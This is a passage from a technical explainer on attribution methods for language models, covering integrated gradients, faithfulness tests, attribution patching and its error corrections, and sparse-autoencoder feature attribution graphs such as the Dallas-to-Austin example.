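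SLALOM is a simplified model that ignores word order and gives a word the same value regardless of its neighbours, so it can't represent how "useless" modifies "medicine".

### Half a word

With text, most of the IG score also comes from gradients at inputs the model was not trained on. A point halfway between a blank embedding and the embedding of "dying" usually matches no word, whereas a picture halfway between black and a photograph is still a dim photograph.

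*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) plots the gradients along this path for a prompt that Llama 3.2 1B could continue with "liberal". Plain saliency scored "Columbia", a sensible clue, highest. IG gave disproportionately high scores to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia". The distortion came mainly from points near the all-zero baseline, where the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. Language models tend to attend heavily to those tokens regardless of their content, a pattern called an attention sink. Further along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and".

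Layer normalisation probably helps explain why the gradients are so large when embeddings are very small. It rescales even these embeddings to a standard size, so a tiny absolute change to an embedding at 1% of its normal magnitude has about 100 times its usual effect. A completeness check wouldn't reveal this problem.

Sanyal and Ren adapted IG to discrete text in 2021, but changing the path leaves the choice of baseline open. If the medicine prompt has log-odds of 1.1, different baselines could give totals such as these:

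| Baseline | Its log-odds | Sum of the IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero embeddings | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Padding tokens | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "Doing something for some person is morally" | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the totals follow from completeness. The division among the words also changes, because any word that appears in the same position in both the prompt and the neutral sentence scores zero. Published comparisons use different baselines. Liu and colleagues used all-zero embeddings for IG, while Edin and colleagues used a whitespace token as the reference for GIM.

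One remedy is to train the model on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learned to reconstruct texts with a random share of the words replaced by mask tokens. A mask token is therefore a familiar input that means "no information here". Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, this remedy requires training a new model, and an input halfway between a mask token and a word would still be unfamiliar.

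Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blank embeddings altogether. Their score for "dying" compares the probability of the answer given the full prompt with its average probability when any token in the vocabulary could stand in that position:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

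The average weights each replacement by the probability the model assigns it given the words on both sides, so most of the weight falls on plausible sentences. But if the other words make "dying" easy to guess, averaging over its replacements changes the output little, and the word gets a low score even if the verdict depends on the illness. The exact calculation also has a term for every token in the vocabulary.

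### Second derivatives and new targets

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address saturation in a different way from IG. Their method adds second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. The score for token $i$ is

$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that flows to the final position, $S_i$ measures the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when the token is masked. Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

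They present the second derivatives as a way to capture interactions, but the formula for $S_i$ uses only the part of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) that relates a token's embedding to itself. It omits the parts that contain interactions between two words. In the toy model $f = -2s + 3sm$, the theft and the child interact strongly, but the second derivative of $f$ with respect to either one alone is zero, so $S_i$ would be zero for both.

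HETA's reported gains over IG are very large. On GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a comprehensiveness test of long-range word relations, against 1.87 for IG. On texts that combined an irrelevant story with a relevant science passage, HETA scored 4.80 and IG −0.34. This second score is defined as the share of credit on relevant words minus the share on the story. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the published figures must be on some other scale, and the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The comprehensiveness test blanks out words and measures the change in output, which favors HETA because it includes a masking term. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA needs more time and memory than simpler methods.

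Jacobian Scopes keep the first derivative and change what it measures. If $y$ is the model's final vector before the unembedding, a token's influence is

$$\lVert v^{\top} J_i \rVert, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

where $v$ is a chosen direction. If $v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for "justified", the result is plain saliency for that word's logit, which Liu and colleagues call Semantic Scope. In Fisher Scope, $v$ is the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the whole next-token distribution. In Temperature Scope, it is the direction of $y$ itself, and the length of $y$ in that direction controls how concentrated the probabilities are. Each score takes a single backward pass, compared with about 20 for IG in their experiments.

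They tested six models with one to four billion parameters on two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage and of a translation from German. They blanked out the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. For each model and task, they then compared the best Scope with the better of IG and gradient times input. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. One was inconclusive, and IG was better for Gemma 3 4B on translation.

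The improvements were mostly modest. For Llama 3.2 1B on the story passages, the fall was 1.32 for the best Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random choices. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, which had three chances at the best result compared with two for the older methods. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chosen tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 cases, so IG's one win depended on how they removed the tokens.

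Fisher and Temperature Scope usually matched or beat methods that use the target word, even though neither uses it. They are less useful for explaining a verdict, because neither contrasts "justified" with "wrong". Setting $v$ to the difference between the two words' unembedding rows would add the contrast, but the result would be the plain saliency of the log-odds.

### Do the tests of faithfulness agree?

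Claims that one method is more faithful than another depend on tests that remove words, which have their own faults. HETA's main results use Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which blank out each token's embedding at random. Soft-NS tests sufficiency by keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, while Soft-NC tests comprehensiveness by blanking each token with that probability.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method can do well on Soft-NS simply by giving high scores to many words. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and IG kept 18. The random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089, though they contained no information about the model. HETA's advantage on these tests could therefore partly reflect how many words it keeps or removes.

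Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method has the same average score and keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. Huang and Chan also ran two older tests. Deletion removes words from the highest score downwards and records how often the model's answer flips, while insertion adds them back in the same order. These are some of their averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

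| Method | Sufficiency, equal retention (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, equal retention (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
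| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Raw attention is the best of these methods on deletion but worse than random on comprehensiveness. The comprehensiveness result depends on one of the five datasets, the yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, attention averages 0.57 and random scores 0.50.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, a heatmap may mislead its readers, since people look mainly at the few darkest words.

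Equalising the number of words doesn't make the blanked-out prompts any more like normal text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

It also doesn't settle whether attention should adapt after the words are removed. If it does, other tokens can compensate, as in self-repair. In a second version of their tests, Huang and Chan froze the attention weights from the original run. Both versions are legitimate, but the second measures only the content that each word had carried. In that version, raw attention rose above random scores on comprehensiveness for Llama, 0.516 against 0.466.

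### What survives a change of test?

IG does not consistently improve on simpler gradient methods. In Edin and colleagues' comparison, IG had better comprehensiveness than gradient times input on all six datasets with Gemma 2 2B, but worse on all six with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In Huang and Chan's tests on Llama, the two methods were nearly tied on sufficiency, and gradient times input was slightly ahead on the other three measures. Rough approximations of the integral may explain some of these results. Huang and Chan used 16 points along the path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed.

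The advantage of propagation rules designed for transformers seems better supported. AttnLRP beat IG on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in nearly every combination that Edin and colleagues tried. Leemann and colleagues ran a deletion test on different models, in which lower scores are better, and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.04 while IG scored 0.50. But all of these tests remove words, so they could share a bias.

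Gradient scores also beat random scores on deletion, insertion and equal-retention sufficiency, by a wide margin in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments. The exception is equal-retention comprehensiveness, where IG and random scores both averaged 0.499 on Mistral 7B.

IG may work better when each score covers a longer piece of text. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues applied it to prompts that contain several worked examples. They found that it reliably captured how much each example influenced the answer, and that later examples generally received higher scores, in line with methods that don't use gradients. The prompt's format also affected how well IG worked. This result may be more favourable than the token-level ones because an error on one word matters less when the score covers a whole example.

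These tests are also little help in checking the direction of a word's influence. Liu and colleagues compared only the sizes of the scores, and the soft tests use scores as probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. A method could do well on either kind of test while confusing the words that favour "justified" with those that favour "wrong".

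## How well do gradients approximate activation patching?

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another, then measures how far the answer shifts and in which direction. Both runs can use natural prompts, unlike tests that remove words. Measuring the shift exactly takes a separate run for each part of the network, so researchers often estimate it with gradients. The estimates are accurate for some parts of some models and badly wrong for others.

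### Copying an activation between prompts

Activation patching needs a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" can be paired with "Stealing medicine for a quick resale is morally". Both have eight words, so if each word is one token, every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Suppose the log-odds of "justified" against "wrong" are 1.1 for the child and −2.9 for the resale. The experiment takes three runs:

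1. Run the model on the child prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the resale prompt and record the log-odds of −2.9.
3. Run it on the resale prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at "morally", with the stored one. All later layers recompute their results from the new value.

If the third run gives −0.9, the patch moved the log-odds by 2.0, half the gap between the two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A patch that shifts the second answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" carried over information about the landmark.

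A heatmap might give "dying" a high score, but it doesn't show where in the network the information about the illness goes. Patching the whole residual stream at one position and layer can trace it. Before the first layer, copying the vector at "dying" has the same effect as typing "dying" in place of "quick". After the last layer, copying the vector at "morally" always restores the full 1.1, because the model predicts from that vector alone. Patching at the layers in between shows at which layer information about the child reaches "morally".

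Patching can also distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways, which integrated gradients (IG) cannot do.

### What the result depends on

A patch tests only what differs between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Both prompts here describe a theft, so a head that only detects stealing would have nearly the same activation in both. Patching that head would change almost nothing, even if the verdict depends on it.

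The resale pair also changes several things at once, including the illness, the child's age and the thief's motive. Pairing "for a dying child" with "from a dying child" keeps every word that evokes pity. A head that changes the verdict in that pair must respond to more than the presence of those words.

The direction of the copy matters too. Copying an activation from the child prompt into the resale prompt tests whether it is enough to restore a lenient verdict, while copying the other way tests whether the model still gives that verdict without the child prompt's activation. If two heads carry information about the child's need and either is enough to produce "justified", copying one head's activation into the resale run fully restores that answer, but replacing one head's activation in the child run changes nothing.

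The experimenter also chooses which output number to measure, as with token scores, and the position and size of the patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes patches that cover whole layers, attention heads or single neurons. A larger patch usually carries over more of the answer but gives a less precise location.

### One gradient for every component

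Patching each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads at each of eight positions takes 8,192 runs, which is feasible for one short prompt. There are far more neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Let $a$ be an activation in the run we want to change, $a'$ its counterpart from the other prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$. A Taylor expansion of the log-odds gives

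$$\Delta = f(a + \delta) - f(a) = \nabla_a f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \cdots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Two forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so three passes replace thousands or billions.

Attribution patching is close to gradient times input. The main difference is that $\delta$ is the change to an activation from another prompt, whereas gradient times input uses the change to zero. Both methods fail when the output curves between the two points.

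The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ shows how large the error can be. Suppose $a = 4$ and the patch lowers it by 8, to −4. The exact change is

$$\sigma(-4) - \sigma(4) = 0.018 - 0.982 = -0.964$$

The slope at 4 is 0.0177, so the first-order estimate is $0.0177 \times (-8) = -0.14$, about a seventh of the true change. The second derivative there is −0.0170, so the second-order term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 64 \times (-0.0170) = -0.54$. This brings the estimate to −0.69, which is much closer but still more than a quarter too small.

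The estimate can also be too large. If $a$ starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, the same patch changes the output by −0.50, but the first-order estimate is −2.0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found similar overestimates when it applied the method to connections between components. The estimates were typically about twice the size of the measured effects and fit them only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$).

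### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The logistic example applies to attention in a transformer. When only one position's attention score changes, its softmax weight follows a logistic curve. If a head gives "child" a weight of 0.98, a small change to the score barely changes the weight, so the gradient is small. A patch that lowers the weight to 0.02 could still change the verdict.

Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, mainly among the queries and keys that determine attention. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This captures the whole change in the attention weight and adds less computation than two forward passes.

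AtP\* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the log-odds by 1.0 directly and lowers them by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of its true size. AtP\* reduces this problem by running an extra backward pass for each layer with that layer's contribution blocked, then averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

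Even without these corrections, attribution patching found important components more efficiently than the other approximations that Kramár and colleagues tried. It worked only somewhat less well when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to shortlist components and then patching those. Patching the shortlist exposes overestimated effects but not the components that the estimates missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the missed effects.

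Their comparison measures how well the estimates rank components by the size of their effects. It does not show that the estimates have the right size or sign, and the sign determines whether a component pushes the model towards "justified" or "wrong".

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the size of the error directly. They split it into two parts:

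$$\Delta - \nabla_a f \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert \delta \rVert^3}{6}$$

The first part comes from the curvature at the starting activation. The remainder $\Phi$ comes from changes in the curvature along the way, and $L_3$ limits how fast those changes can be. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the original estimate:

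$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a f \cdot \delta|}$$

The curvature term is small compared with the estimate when the score is near 0, and about as large as the estimate when the score is near 1, where it could change the estimate's sign. In the logistic example that starts at 4, the score is $0.54 / 0.14$, or about 3.9, which is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. But starting at 0 gives a score of 0, because the second derivative there is zero, and the estimate is still four times too large. A low score is reassuring only if the curvature stays fairly steady along the patch.

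On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong.

The curvature in $H$ is that of the whole network after the patched component, and it poorly matches the component's own curvature. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three model families and found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, with a correlation of only 0.04 between them. Correcting the estimates with a neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

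The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on which part of the network is patched. Its median error was 4% to 7% for attention heads in four models, but 42% to 45% for the full residual stream in the two models where Zhang and Wang tested it. Exact patching of the residual stream takes relatively little compute. Tracing the medicine prompt this way requires one run per layer and position, or 256 runs for 32 layers and eight tokens.

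### Correcting the estimates

A second backward pass can compute the product $H\delta$ needed for the curvature term directly, without constructing the whole Hessian, which would be enormous. Zhang and Wang measured the total computation at about 2.8 times that of ordinary attribution patching.

One correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so they also divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculate both derivatives at each one:

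$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla f(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the logistic example, one step gives −0.69, two give −1.21 and five give −0.98, while the true value is −0.96. The error falls overall, but the estimate goes from too small in magnitude with one step to too large with two.

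Zhang and Wang tested the correction on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They also tested factual statements. These are the average errors for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, 10 steps |
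|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

IG here integrates the gradient along the path from one activation to the other. By completeness, it should give the exact effect of the patch if the steps are fine enough. Yet both IG and the five-step correction had errors of about 41% on the factual task. Coarse steps could explain these errors, but for Pythia-410M the IG error was no lower with 35 steps (18.5%) than with 10. Some of the reported error may come from something other than curvature.

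The correction can still change which components look important. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. When whole phrases changed, as with "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum", the correction also reduced the error, by 54% for GPT-2 and 59% for Pythia-410M. Changing "a dying child" to "a quick resale" is more like these phrase changes than the single-token replacements in the other tests.

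GIM, the gradient correction that did well on word-removal tests, did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tasks. These results are compatible because GIM removes the effect of self-repair from the gradient, whereas patching one component measures the answer after the rest of the network has compensated.

### Is the correction worth its cost?

A correction is useful only if it takes less time than exact patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both, along with ordinary attribution patching, on the neurons of Gemma 2 9B. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. The five-step correction took about 170 seconds for only 256 neurons. Ordinary attribution patching took 0.3 seconds, and its error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect.

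Their own method measures the exact effects of 256 neurons. It uses 64 of them, spread across the range of estimated effects, to find the typical error, then shifts the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by that amount. This works because many errors for the same prompt have the same sign. The method reduced the error to between 0.7% and 1.2%, in under 3 seconds per layer. However, their error measure is a total over all neurons, so a low value doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular neuron.

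Relevance patching keeps the cost of ordinary attribution patching and replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation in its place. They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of name sentences. The table gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

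| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in almost every case, with the largest gains for feed-forward outputs. But neither method tracked exact patching closely in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the size of the true effects could still have a correlation of 1.

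### Agreement can depend on the model

Two robot-control models show how much reliability can vary. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms or changing "left" to "right". They then used both kinds of patching to find the layers where the changes affected the movements.

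The correlation between the effects estimated by attribution patching and those measured by exact patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 and not statistically significant for π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, attribution patching estimated effects near zero or slightly positive in four layers of π0.5, while exact patching found strongly negative ones. A similar error on the medicine prompt would make a layer that pushes the model towards "wrong" seem to have no effect, or even to push it away from "wrong".

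The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. Both also output movements instead of words, so we can infer little from the figures about how often a language model would have the same problem. The figures do show that good agreement in one model is weak evidence of good agreement in another. Anyone who relies on attribution patching for a moral prompt should check a sample of the estimates, including their signs, against exact patches in the same model.

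### How patching itself can mislead

Activation patching measures the effect of one intervention exactly, but researchers can still misinterpret the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched activation is the only cause. A failed patch doesn't prove that the activation is irrelevant, either.

One activation may also carry several kinds of information. A head's output at "morally" could combine information about the child's need, the child's age and the emotional tone of the sentence, and copying it transfers all three. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing other families of prompts and patching unrelated states as a control. If an activation from a sentence about the weather raises the log-odds as much as one from the child prompt, the shift probably has little to do with the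 child.

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, so it can put the network in a state that no natural prompt would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that such states are common, though not always harmful. It also describes how patching only some directions within an activation can switch on a normally dormant pathway and change the answer through a mechanism the model wasn't using. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

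Averaging over many prompt pairs can also hide real effects. Kramár and colleagues note that a component may matter a great deal for one prompt but get a low average because it does nothing for the others. For example, an attention head that responds only to mentions of sick children might look unimportant across a varied set of moral dilemmas.

Patching one component at a time also misses interactions. Suppose copying head A from the child prompt raises the log-odds from −2.9 to −0.9, and copying head B alone raises them to −2.4. If the effects were additive, copying both would give −0.4. If copying both gives 1.1 instead, the interaction between the heads adds 1.5, which neither single patch detects.

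*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested pairs of sites in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when both sites were patched together. The paper proposes a test that compares four runs, much like the four values in the example: neither head patched, A alone, B alone and both. In the example, patching A after B raises the log-odds by 3.5, so an explanation that assigns head A a fixed contribution of 2.0 needs this check.

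## Do sparse features show what token scores leave out?

Activation patching copies everything an activation encodes, so it cannot separate the child's need from the child's age when one vector encodes both. Sparse features are an attempt to split such a vector into parts that people can name and score with gradients.

### Splitting an activation into features

Researchers could score individual neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own.

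A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder gives each feature a score, a selection rule keeps a few of the scores, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. For an activation $x$,

$$p = Ex + c, \qquad z = \text{TopK}(p), \qquad x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + e$$

Here $p$ contains the scores, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest positive ones and sets the rest to zero. The coefficient $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are constants, and $e$ is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training makes $e$ small on average. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) reports that public SAEs for two layers of the small model Pythia-70M, which keep 16 of 32,768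 features, leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained.

A transcoder is similar in structure to an SAE, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed training it to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so that it can replace the block. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains.

With both methods, researchers have to label the features themselves, by reading passages in which a feature is active and looking at which output words it promotes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found it easiest to label features that respond to one word or promote one word. The abstract features in the middle layers took more work, and human labels were generally more reliable than automatic ones. Some features don't fit a single label. For example, one that they grouped under "Michael Jordan"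 responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis that may be wrong even when it seems plausible. For example, a feature that researchers have labelled "harm to a child" might activate on any sad news story that mentions a child.

### Giving credit to features

Once an activation is a weighted sum of features, gradient times input works on the features just as it does on embeddings. The slope of the log-odds $f$ with respect to a coefficient is the gradient along that feature's direction, so the feature's score is

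$$G_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x f)$$

A feature's score, its coefficient times its slope, estimates how much the log-odds would fall if the feature were absent. Suppose that at "morally" a feature for a life at stake has a coefficient of 2 and a slope of 0.9, and a feature for theft has a coefficient of 3 and a slope of −0.5. Their scores are 1.8 and −1.5, which add up to 0.3. The unexplained part $e$ also has a score, $e \cdot \nabla_x f$. If that score is 0.4, the unexplained part contributes more than the two features combined.

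The chain rule can pass the feature scores back to the words, showing which words activated an important feature. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, did this for language models that classify patients with Alzheimer's disease. They judged the results by stability and sparseness, which are different from faithfulness.

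Sparse features are appealing for value-laden prompts because a feature could represent harm to a child where no single word does. The same feature could be active for both "medicine for a dying child" and "the pills that will keep a toddler alive". It could also distinguish "for a dying child" from "from a dying child", which contain the same emotive words. A high score for such a feature would support the claim that the model had represented a consideration, which a high token score cannot do. Researchers have looked for features like this on moral prompts, but the method is easier to check on questions with known answers.

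### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, they built an attribution graph, which maps the estimated influences between the prompt's tokens, the active features and the output. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe the procedure:

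1. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, and add back whatever it gets wrong on this prompt as "error nodes". The outputs then match the original model exactly.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
3. Give each connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to it.
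4. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the answer, then group the remaining features by hand.

The weight in step 3 is again gradient times input. It is exact here because step 2 removed every nonlinearity between the two features.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote saying a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside these two steps. A token heatmap might have coloured "Dallas" and "capital", but it could not have shown Texas, because the word is not in the prompt.

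Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

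The swap is the strongest evidence of the three because it shows that the answer depends on an intermediate state in the way we would expect if the label "Texas" is correct. An equivalent test for the medicine prompt would replace a feature for saving a life with one for making a profit, then check whether the model's verdict changed to the one it gives for resale.

### What the graph leaves unexplained

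The error nodes have no labels and no incoming connections, so we can't trace any reasoning that passes through them. They can matter a lot. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of a smaller 18-layer model with its largest transcoder and left out the error nodes, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

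Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". When the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. In the medicine prompt, "for" and "from" could work in the same way. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to break down attention.

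Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The simplified diagrams omit much more. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The low success rate is partly due to the size of the full computation. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) needed about 26,000 SAE features to recover at least 60% of a single prediction by Gemma 2 2B.

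A transcoder can also reproduce a model's output through different steps from the ones the model used. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model whose true computation was known, that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and that the usual sparsity penalties encourage this. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. This fault removes steps, so it would not have created a false Texas step. But because of it, a graph linking "dying" directly to "justified" would be weak evidence that the model had skipped any intermediate consideration.

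### Do feature scores predict interventions?

Researchers often collect many prompts, find the features whose activity rises and falls with some behaviour, and then suppress or strengthen those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations generally do not determine the effect of the intervention.

Suppose that features for need, $n$, and for childhood, $c$, have equal coefficients in every prompt that a researcher collects. Two models of the log-odds, $n + c$ and $2n$, would then fit the data equally well. When both features are 1, setting $c$ to zero lowers the log-odds by 1 in the first model and does not change them in the second. The gradient with respect to $c$ is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so it also distinguishes them.

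Real models show the same gap. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a correlation-type method had ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A single backward pass closely predicted both results.

Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of models and SAEs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes (simple regressions of the output on feature activity) predicted the sign correctly in only 17% to 35%. They probably did worse than chance in part because a probe that reads only the last position predicts no change for a feature that is active only at earlier ones.

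Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They applied SHAP, integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input to SAE features in GPT-2 Small, using sentences from film reviews. They then removed or strengthened features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its log-odds for "wonderful" against "awful".

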